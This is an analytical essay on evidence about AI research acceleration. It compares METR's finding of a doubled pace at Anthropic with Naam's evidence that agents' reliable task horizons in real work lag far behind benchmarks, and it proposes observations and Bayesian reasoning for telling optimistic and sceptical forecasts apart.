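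The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports what employees said they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The compute answer implies a gain of 1.4 times if compute and labor are weighted equally, or twofold if compute has a weight of two-thirds. These figures come from hypothetical questions at a different company, but they are far below 12-fold and close to the 1.4- to twofold gains in METR's survey of technical workers.

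### How reliable are METR's conclusions?

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the removal made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

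METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it access and free use of their models. Its team disagreed about the evidence, but most people on the project came to believe in the doubling. They were sceptical at first, which makes the finding somewhat more credible.

It's hard to say which result Anthropic would have preferred. The company was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to look fast, but its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic published in August and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

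The size of the acceleration also depends on the baseline. METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If a normal rate for those years would have been 25% higher, the acceleration is about 1.5-fold rather than 1.9-fold.

OpenAI's numbers make this a serious concern. Its models gained 16.4 points a year on its own version of the ECI, only 17% more than Epoch AI's figure for the whole field. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, so if AI's help were enough to double the pace of research, OpenAI should probably show a larger rise. The comparison is rough because the periods overlap, the indices differ, and OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer. Anthropic may also use agents better than OpenAI does. But part of Anthropic's acceleration could come from catching up after a slow start.

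The AECI consists mainly of tasks that are easy to check, and METR isn't sure how far the doubling extends to broader, less well-defined work. METR also says its estimate might be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the AECI has sometimes understated how much models' real-world impact grew.

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, or data would significantly hold back progress in the next 12 months. This is the most important finding for the bottleneck argument, but METR has little confidence in it. METR's view of the different bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and readers can't follow the reasoning because Anthropic removed the analysis.

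The finding on compute is probably the firmest. Data centres take so long to build that a company already knows roughly how much compute it will have next year, but it can't order algorithmic ideas in advance. METR's list of four inputs leaves out other possible limits, including electricity, investors' patience and the supply of good research judgement.

### Naam's contrary reading

In an article published on 21 November, Naam compared agents' 80% horizons in OpenAI's and Google's own work with those expected from benchmark scores and forecasts. The Google figures come from its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon.

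| Source of the expected 80% horizon | Times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon | Times longer than Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of the same models | 33 | 41 |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Benchmark scores of the leading models on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the ratios in the last row gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

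The benchmark-based horizons start from ECI scores. Since the ECI has risen in a straight line and METR's horizons exponentially, a fixed number of ECI points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. In its simplest form, the relationship is

$$\log_2 H = a + \frac{E}{b}$$

where $H$ is the horizon, $E$ is the ECI score, and $b$ is the number of points per doubling. Models with both an ECI score and a measured horizon provide the values of $a$ and $b$. For example, o1 has a score of 142.7 and a 50% horizon of 39 minutes, while GPT-5 has 150 and 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon doubled 1.8 times over 7.3 points, or once every four points. Claude Fable 5, with 162.5 points, would then have a 50% horizon of about 20 hours.

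Two models are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the result is sensitive to the number of points per doubling. Fable 5's horizon would be 41 hours with three points per doubling and 13 hours with five. The 26.7 hours in the table are also far beyond the 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview. The comparison with the companies' own models is safer because it implies horizons of only six or seven hours.

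### Three objections to Naam's comparison

Naam responds to three objections in an addendum, and his figures can be tested against each of them.

#### The choice of index

A general index may not accurately predict how well a model does a particular kind of work. In *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math*, Epoch AI (2026) found that Claude models do better on software benchmarks than their general ECI scores suggest, and worse on mathematics. If OpenAI's and Google's models are weaker at research engineering than their general scores imply, Naam's expected horizons are too long.

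But a 33-fold gap is about five doublings. Each doubling corresponds to four points on the index, so the index would have to be wrong by about 20 points to explain the whole gap. That is the difference between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the mathematics score was within one point of the general score. A better index might shrink the gap but is very unlikely to close it.

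#### Anthropic's lead

Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic's agents may be able to do much longer tasks, but that wouldn't affect the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with estimates for the *same* models. It could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which are about four times as large and use the leading models as the standard. It might also help explain why METR found a doubling at Anthropic, whereas OpenAI's scores had risen only a little faster than the general trend.

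#### Impossible tasks

This objection does the most damage to the 33-fold figure. In real work, a researcher may ask an agent for something that nobody could do, such as making a bad idea work or fixing a fault without access to the right machine. If a share $q$ of tasks is impossible and the agent completes a share $S(t)$ of the others at length $t$, its measured success rate is

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-q)\,S(t)$$

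With a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon falls by almost half if 10% of tasks are impossible, and by nearly three-quarters if 15% are. At 20% there is no 80% horizon, because even a perfect agent would fail one task in five. Having 19.5% of tasks be impossible would alone produce the entire 33-fold gap.

Success rates on longer tasks provide a check. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. An agent with an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours (33 times 12 minutes) should complete about 90% of three-hour tasks if the hazard rate is constant. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, it would still complete 72%. The rate would fall to 46% only if about half of the tasks were impossible, which is hard to believe because researchers chose to delegate them.

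So there is a real gap, but 33 is probably a misleading measure of its size. OpenAI's agents also completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, a small drop from 46% on tasks half as long. With a constant hazard rate, the success rate would have fallen to 21%. If the two October figures are treated as results for three-hour and six-hour tasks, a Weibull curve through them gives an 80% horizon of about 10 minutes, close to Naam's 12, and a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 20 minutes.

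The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate. If the 80% horizon on benchmarks is between a fifth and a third of the 50% horizon, a model with 6.6 hours at 80% has roughly 20 to 33 hours at 50%, which is 9 to 14 times the estimate from OpenAI's data. Benchmarks still make the models look about ten times more capable than they are in this work, but the 12-minute figure makes them sound much less useful than they are, since the agents finish nearly half of their three-hour tasks.

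### Are horizons in real work growing more slowly?

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew so slowly from June to October.

OpenAI's figures for longer tasks look better. In March, its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. By October, they completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, a higher rate than they had achieved on the two-to-four-hour tasks in March. The length of task they could complete at a given success rate in that range had therefore more than doubled in seven months. Weibull curves fitted to both pairs of figures suggest that it grew about fourfold, doubling about every three and a half months. METR's public series has recently grown at about the same rate.

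Both patterns can occur together if agents got much better at long tasks but still failed some short ones for reasons unrelated to length, such as the request being impossible from the start. The 80% horizon would then barely move, because it depends on eliminating nearly all failures.

The data are too weak to settle whether compounding bottlenecks could cap AI capabilities. As *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* notes, OpenAI's staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The success rates overstate progress if staff learned to avoid hopeless requests, and understate it if they became more ambitious. The measurements also rely on an AI agent to classify the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded cases where the result was uncertain, according to the September edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026).

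### What OpenAI's agents do all day

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and by October the figure had reached $2,400. But over the six months before the September report, people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

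Success rates also vary a great deal with the kind of work:

| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

This list only partly fits the usual explanation that AI does well when results are easy to check. Code for serving models is at the bottom, even though programs are among the easiest things to check. The reason may be that this code has to work with many other systems and under heavy use, and a simple test won't show whether it does. TechRadar reports broader categories with less extreme results, such as 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

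More agent activity doesn't guarantee more progress. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and thinks that compute may matter more as other limits ease. One episode suggests that chips are already scarce. In August, new security rules led OpenAI to cut the computing power for one group of training experiments with its Astra models by 59% in a week. Experiments with other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so researchers evidently had plenty of other uses for it.

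Heavy spending on agents may also bring little improvement. In METR's NanoGPT experiment, agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People, at $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, would achieve only one or two per cent for that money, so agents can be the better choice for small, early gains. But doubling the speed would cost about $175,000 at the human rate, and agents that had stopped improving would not get there however much was spent. OpenAI's heaviest users spent $23,000 or more a day on agents in October, but they were presumably working on many problems at once, so the same limit needn't apply to their total spending.

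### How both readings can be true

METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models are improving, while Naam looked at how much work a model can reliably finish alone. An agent can speed up research considerably without being reliable. Suppose that a task takes a researcher three hours, that checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes, and that the researcher starts again from scratch if the attempt failed. At a success rate of $p$, the task takes

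$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 3(1-p) \text{ hours}$$

of the researcher's time on average. At March's success rate of 23%, that is 2.6 hours, which hardly makes the agent worth the trouble. At October's 46% it is just under two hours, so the researcher works about 1.5 times as fast. The agent is nowhere near an 80% success rate on such tasks, but it already saves a third of the time.

If checking takes an hour and a half instead, the total at 46% is 3.1 hours, and using the agent takes longer than not using it. Work that is hard to check therefore benefits less from AI even when agents are as good at it as at other work, and they are usually worse at it.

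The clearest evidence of that weakness comes from an experiment described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Researchers took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. Some of the directions the agents proposed impressed them, but the agents soon dropped those ideas based on poor or synthetic data. The agents gave up their most ambitious goals on the first day and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. When their own automated reviews found problems, the agents mostly added caveats to the paper.

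The agents had time and money left but made poor decisions about how to use them. These failures have little in common with running out of skill halfway through a long task. However, two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them.

The companies' own accounts agree. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claims that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but admits large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. At OpenAI, planning made up only a tiny part of what agents wrote. Researchers there credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. However, some who worked on pre-training had developed ideas together with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

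Counting discoveries would avoid the problems of benchmarks and staff surveys. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to look for an acceleration due to language models. But these fields too favour work that is easy to check, since an attack can be tested, a proof verified and a faster algorithm timed. Even a sharp rise in discoveries there wouldn't answer Naam's doubts about messier research.

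Revenue covers a wider range of work, because customers pay for whatever they find useful. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Much of this rise in the growth rate comes from Anthropic's increasing share of the total. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate would rise even if neither company sped up.

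### Does either reading point to a ceiling?

METR's findings are evidence against the strictest versions of the scarce-input argument. If AI couldn't speed up half of research work, Amdahl's law would allow research to go at most twice as fast, but the rough calculation above requires algorithms to improve 3.5 times as fast. This isn't a clean test, because Anthropic's compute was also growing, and the low end of METR's range is consistent with the twofold limit. Twelve months without visible bottlenecks is also weak evidence about 2030.

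Naam's 33-fold gap could reflect a delay rather than a ceiling. If the companies' internal horizons double every four months, as METR's public ones roughly do, they will grow 33-fold in about 20 months. If they double only every eight months, that will take more than three years, the gap between benchmarks and real work will keep growing, and progress will be slower in the work people care about most. A ceiling would require the internal horizons to stop growing, but OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks at least doubled between March and October.

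People on both sides have measured progress against the AI 2027 scenario, with opposite results. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts METR's doubling several months ahead of the scenario's schedule, while Naam finds the scenario's task lengths more than 100 times too long. If both are right, Anthropic reached the scenario's research speed with much less independent AI than the scenario assumed.

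This makes it hard to know how to update a forecast. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so METR's result is a reason to expect faster progress than he did. Naam notes that the leaders of the AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, still projected an early takeoff in their recent updates, and he thinks the new data should change their minds. Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that research could be close to fully automated by the end of that year. That would require AI to become good at choosing research questions as well as answering them, and so far most of the evidence of rapid progress is about answering them.

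## Which observations would tell the two views apart?

METR and Naam can both be right, so more data of the kinds they used might not settle anything. An observation helps only if scaling optimists and sceptics expected it with clearly different probabilities. Let $O$ mean that the optimists are right, $S$ that the sceptics are right, and $E$ that a particular observation occurs. Bayes' rule then gives

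$$\frac{P(O \mid E)}{P(S \mid E)} = \frac{P(O)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid O)}{P(E \mid S)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that optimists see a 70% chance that 80% horizons will at least quadruple next year, and sceptics see a 30% chance. If it happens, that result multiplies the odds that the optimists are right by 70/30, or about 2.3. Someone who began at 50% confidence in the optimists' view should move to 70%. Three independent observations of this strength would multiply the odds by about 13 and take the same person from 50% to 93%.

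Real observations overlap a lot. Horizons, mathematics scores and the ECI measure many of the same models, which developers trained heavily on tasks that a computer can check. Suppose that after seeing the first of three such results, optimists would expect each of the other two with 90% probability and sceptics with 80%. Each of those two then multiplies the odds by only 1.125. All three together multiply the odds by about 3 instead of 13, and confidence in the optimists' view reaches only 75%.

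### Newman's two scenarios

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, Newman (2025) described the slowest and fastest routes to AGI he could defend, then looked for differences between them that outsiders could observe. He defined AGI as AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity.

In his slow scenario, reasoning models keep scoring higher on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, METR's test of machine learning research. But the gains are limited to self-contained problems with clear answers, agents mostly disappoint, and AI only doubles the speed of people looking for new breakthroughs. By 2035, AI has changed the world about as much as smartphones did. The high mathematics scores that optimists like to cite are therefore nearly as likely in the slow scenario as in the fast one.

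Even in the fast scenario, Newman found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028. He expected that path to bring major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. The record so far is mixed:

- Spending on data centres has kept growing geometrically, as he required.
- He wanted to see a larger model that was better across the board, preferably by the end of 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives a best guess, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company had by then done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, from February 2025. OpenAI's pre-training started to improve again only with GPT-5.3, so this sign came late.
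- Agents had to work coherently for hours on tasks without clear answers. OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of the research tasks that take people two to four hours, but the evidence for open-ended work is much weaker.
- He thought AGI within three or four years would need one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models, probably including continuous learning. Genewein and colleagues still counted learning after training among the missing abilities in 2026.

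So some of the fast scenario's predictions are behind schedule, but the slow scenario has been less accurate. In the slow scenario, AI has particular difficulty with problems longer than a few hours, yet models now finish some software tasks that take people a week. Newman considered the speed-up of AI research the most important indicator and doubted that anyone outside the laboratories could see it. METR's work at Anthropic has made it partly visible, and if its finding is right, a twofold speed-up for researchers is too low an estimate.

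### What would change Cotra's and Narayanan's minds?

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan looked for observations on which their views differed. Cotra was then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, and Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton. Narayanan thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can develop, because AI must learn many jobs inside real organisations, where mistakes can be expensive. That would explain why tools that write research reports worked better than agents that go shopping.

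Narayanan said that any of these would count heavily against his view:

- A small team builds an agent reliable enough for shopping or planning a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell.
- An AI learns a real-world skill almost entirely in a laboratory, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.
- By 2025 or 2026, a general assistant can send emails and book flights well enough that he would want to use it.
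- Data from inside AI companies show them rapidly handing AI systems authority over broad areas, including procurement and large sums of money.

AI Futures Project found that AI agents meant to act as assistants struggled to get widespread use in 2025, even though OpenAI released ChatGPT agent that July and showed it booking a trip. The best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during the year, but that still meant failing more than a quarter of the tasks.

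The last test is partly met, because outsiders have now looked inside one company and found a large acceleration. But The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's researchers remained in control and used AI mostly as an assistant, though METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". This level of automation falls short of the handover Narayanan and Cotra discussed. The first two tests remain open.

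Cotra was less explicit about what would prove her wrong. She worried that companies could train AI on games, code and their own internal work, and that the skills would transfer to everything else. In her example, 10 million rounds of practice on video games might reduce the number of real-world examples an AI needs to become a lawyer from 10 million to 10,000. If every job needed its own millions of examples, her worry would be mistaken. Outsiders can't easily check this because they don't know what data a model was trained on.

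Cotra's views have since moved further from Narayanan's. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she calls METR's report on Anthropic the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She now works at METR but had no part in that project and hasn't seen the unredacted report.

### Seven observations for the next three years

Narayanan suggested testing whole worldviews against a collection of indicators, with some human judgement, because a single yes-or-no question is too narrow. Vague predictions are also a poor test. The sceptical *My AI Predictions for 2027* forecast that AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of that year. METR's finding may already contradict this, depending on what "meaningfully" means.

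The predictions below follow from the arguments on each side, though nobody has formally committed to them, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Observation | If the optimists are right | If the sceptics are right | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 99% horizons | They grow as fast as the 50% horizon | They fall further behind it | METR for 80%; no regular source for 99% |
| Gap between benchmarks and real work | It stays the same or shrinks | It widens every year | OpenAI's *Research acceleration*; Google's model documentation |
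| Capabilities after compute growth slows | The ECI still rises by 9 to 14 points a year | It rises by 6 points or less | Epoch AI |
| Work that is hard to check | It improves soon after similar checkable work | It barely improves | METR's open-ended tasks; expert reviews of AI-written papers |
| Research effort per unit of progress | AI supplies the extra effort | The need outgrows what AI supplies, and the pace falls | Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports on their own research |
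| Removal of a bottleneck | Progress is faster for years | Progress speeds up briefly, then another input holds it back | Company reports; METR's assessments |
| Assistants that spend money and send messages | People let them work unsupervised | People still approve each important step | Independent reliability tests; usage figures |

#### Reliability

Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. If the 50% horizon doubles every four months from 16 hours, it will reach 128 hours after a year. The 80% horizon would reach about 25 hours in that year if it doubled at the same rate, but less than 9 hours if it doubled every eight months. METR's intervals are too wide to show a threefold difference in one model, but results from several models in a row should reveal it.

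The two sides differ most at 99% reliability, where the data are worst. An agent that is 98% reliable would fail two or fewer of 228 tasks about one time in six, and so look at least 99% reliable. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes success on enormous software projects but suggests that even the 90% horizon is much shorter.

Narayanan treats reliability as a separate dimension that probably takes a long time to improve. Cotra instead thinks AI lacks one or two abilities, such as noticing its own mistakes and learning from few examples. Once AI reaches human level in those, she thinks reliability might improve without years of work on each task. A sudden jump in 80% and 99% horizons across many fields would favour her view.

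#### The gap between benchmarks and real work

This gap is hard to track because real work changes as AI improves. Newman once proposed measuring the share of live software issues that AI solves on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Cotra pointed out that as soon as AI can solve one kind of issue, people will use it for all issues of that kind, and the remaining issues will be the ones it can't solve. The share could therefore stay flat while AI improved a lot. OpenAI's internal success rates have the same weakness. A company could avoid it by testing each new model on the same sample of real tasks, provided the solutions stayed out of the training data.

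#### Slower compute growth

The compute shortage in the earlier example slowed progress by a third, or by 57% if algorithms slowed too. That would reduce growth from 14 ECI points a year to about 9 in the first case and 6 in the second. Optimists who expect AI researchers to make up the loss would predict more than 9. One year of scores might not be enough to tell 9 from 6, but two or three probably would be. This test may have to wait until 2028 or later, which is when OpenAI's projections showed its compute growth slowing. Scores kept rising in 2025, and AI Futures Project guesses that this happened without a much larger training run, but companies may have put the extra compute into other kinds of training and experiments.

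#### Research effort

Progress can stay steady even while it is getting harder. Cotra estimates that for AI to double Anthropic's overall pace of progress, it initially had to make researchers roughly four to nine times as productive. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the productivity gain has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She guesses that it now has to be roughly tenfold.

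Suppose a year from now the pace is still double, but sustaining it takes a 30-fold gain. Ideas would be rapidly getting harder to find, and progress would slow as soon as AI's help stopped tripling each year. If a 12-fold gain were enough, the pace could last much longer.

Nobody measures these gains well. Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, based on Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. His estimate assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions and conclusion.

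#### New bottlenecks

Both sides expect something to be scarce at any given time, so finding a new bottleneck proves little. They disagree about how much progress happens between one bottleneck and the next. METR found no significant bottleneck in sight for the next 12 months, and this finding can be tested because it has a date. If Anthropic trains normally and its pace of progress still falls back before November 2027, METR will have missed a bottleneck.

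### How earlier forecasts have fared

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, most of whom followed an AI newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
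| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters predicted benchmark scores well, including those who expected human-level machines only after 2030. The difference in accuracy between them and the forecasters who expected such machines sooner wasn't statistically significant, so one year of benchmark scores is almost no evidence of which group was right about the longer term. Revenue is more interesting because it depends on whether customers find AI useful, and even these unusually optimistic forecasters expected only about half of what the companies earned.

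The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, which includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events), was more cautious and did worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews some of its questions. Most forecasters expected an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but AI reached it in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd had predicted 32% on FrontierMath, more than most of the panel, but AI had reached 94% by September.

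Todd scored forecasts for December in October, which is slightly unfair to cautious forecasters because a low forecast can already have failed, while a high one still has two months to come true. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue may turn out to be too high. But the errors in forecasts about mathematics are far too large for this to explain. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though the proof has not yet been formally validated.

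Some predictions for 2025 were much too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human by 2025, and that the AI researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

AI 2027 made unusually detailed predictions, and its authors graded them. By early 2026, measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace by one method of averaging, while the median across individual predictions was 84%. Todd cites a later estimate of 70–90%. The clearest miss was SWE-bench Verified, where the best score made only a fifth of the predicted gain by mid-2025. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule. The 80% horizon was growing 4% faster than in a central run of the scenario's model, but a third slower than in the graph first published, which contained an error.

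Being on schedule in 2025 was also weak evidence about 2027, because the scenario's curve was about to get steeper. The curve reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Todd's forecast for the same date was six hours, and in October he thought that forecast was on track. Closing the 20-fold gap would take another 17 months at one doubling every four months. AI Futures Project had warned that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident whether an AI takeoff would begin in 2027.

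### What could make the data misleading?

Companies may choose to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary slowdown in September 2026, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. OpenAI had already paused some training that summer. In October it stopped training its most advanced models on the live internet because of the risks, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

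Even a short pause can look like a bottleneck. If horizons normally double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year. With a two-month halt they grow 5.7-fold, and anyone who didn't know about the halt would calculate a doubling time of 4.8 months. Comparing companies can help distinguish the two. In October, Moonshot released a Kimi model that scored above GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index. If developers that didn't pause move well past those that did, the pause is the more likely explanation. If they catch up to the paused developers and then stall at the same level, a shared bottleneck becomes more plausible.

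Unreleased models distort the public record of AI progress in both directions. A company that holds back its best model for six months seems to stop improving, then seems to leap ahead when it releases the model. Anthropic's acceleration, for instance, looked smaller before METR included the company's newest internal models.

Redaction weakens evidence without making it worthless. Suppose a finding has an 80% chance of appearing if the optimists are right and an 8% chance if they are wrong, but there is a 20% chance that the hidden evidence doesn't support it, in which case it was 50% likely on either view. The probabilities become 74% and 16.4%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 4.5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reduces the problem a little by including a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. McCandlish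 has promised a separate report with Anthropic's own analysis, according to ETV Bharat, though the company will again decide what to leave out.

Benchmark scores also have little room to rise once models can solve most of the problems. The models Epoch AI had run on SWE-bench Verified had together solved 87% of its problems, so the median forecast of 88% for a single model was very ambitious. The FrontierMath score would hardly change whether AI stopped improving or became ten times better.

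Scores on a saturated test aren't comparable with scores on its replacement. Smaller changes also affect comparisons. The RE-Bench result in the table above covers only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. Running several older models on each new test would show how much of any jump in scores comes from the test itself.

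### Why one year can't settle it

Opinion about when AGI will arrive tends to follow the events of the last few months. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines?* describes how OpenAI's first reasoning models convinced many people that AGI was close, before the mood reversed in the second half of 2025. By early 2026, many experts were predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. Throughout these swings, AI had been getting a bit more useful every month.

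A stalled year would be some evidence of a ceiling, but not strong evidence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that today's methods are close to a ceiling, and that a stall next year is 90% likely if they are and 15% likely if they aren't. The 15% covers stalls with other causes, such as pauses, late data centres or a wait for the next method. A stall would then raise the probability of a nearby ceiling from 5% to 24%. OpenAI's pre-training recovered after almost three flat years, so even a long stall in one source of progress can end.

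A slowdown alone would be even weaker evidence of a cap, because *METR Time Horizons* forecasts a slowdown by 2027 and still gives a median of about three years to AGI.

A year of fast growth would also do little to distinguish the two views. If horizons follow an S-curve with a limit 100 times today's level, their growth rate would be only about 8% below its early value after a year of eightfold growth. That year would rule out any ceiling less than eight times today's level but provide almost no evidence about higher ones.

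A strong case for a ceiling on today's methods would require several developers to increase compute, improve their data and try new training techniques for years, without a deliberate pause, and still gain almost nothing on tests with plenty of room left for improvement. A strong case for a ceiling on AI as a whole would also require fundamentally different methods to stop improving at the same level.
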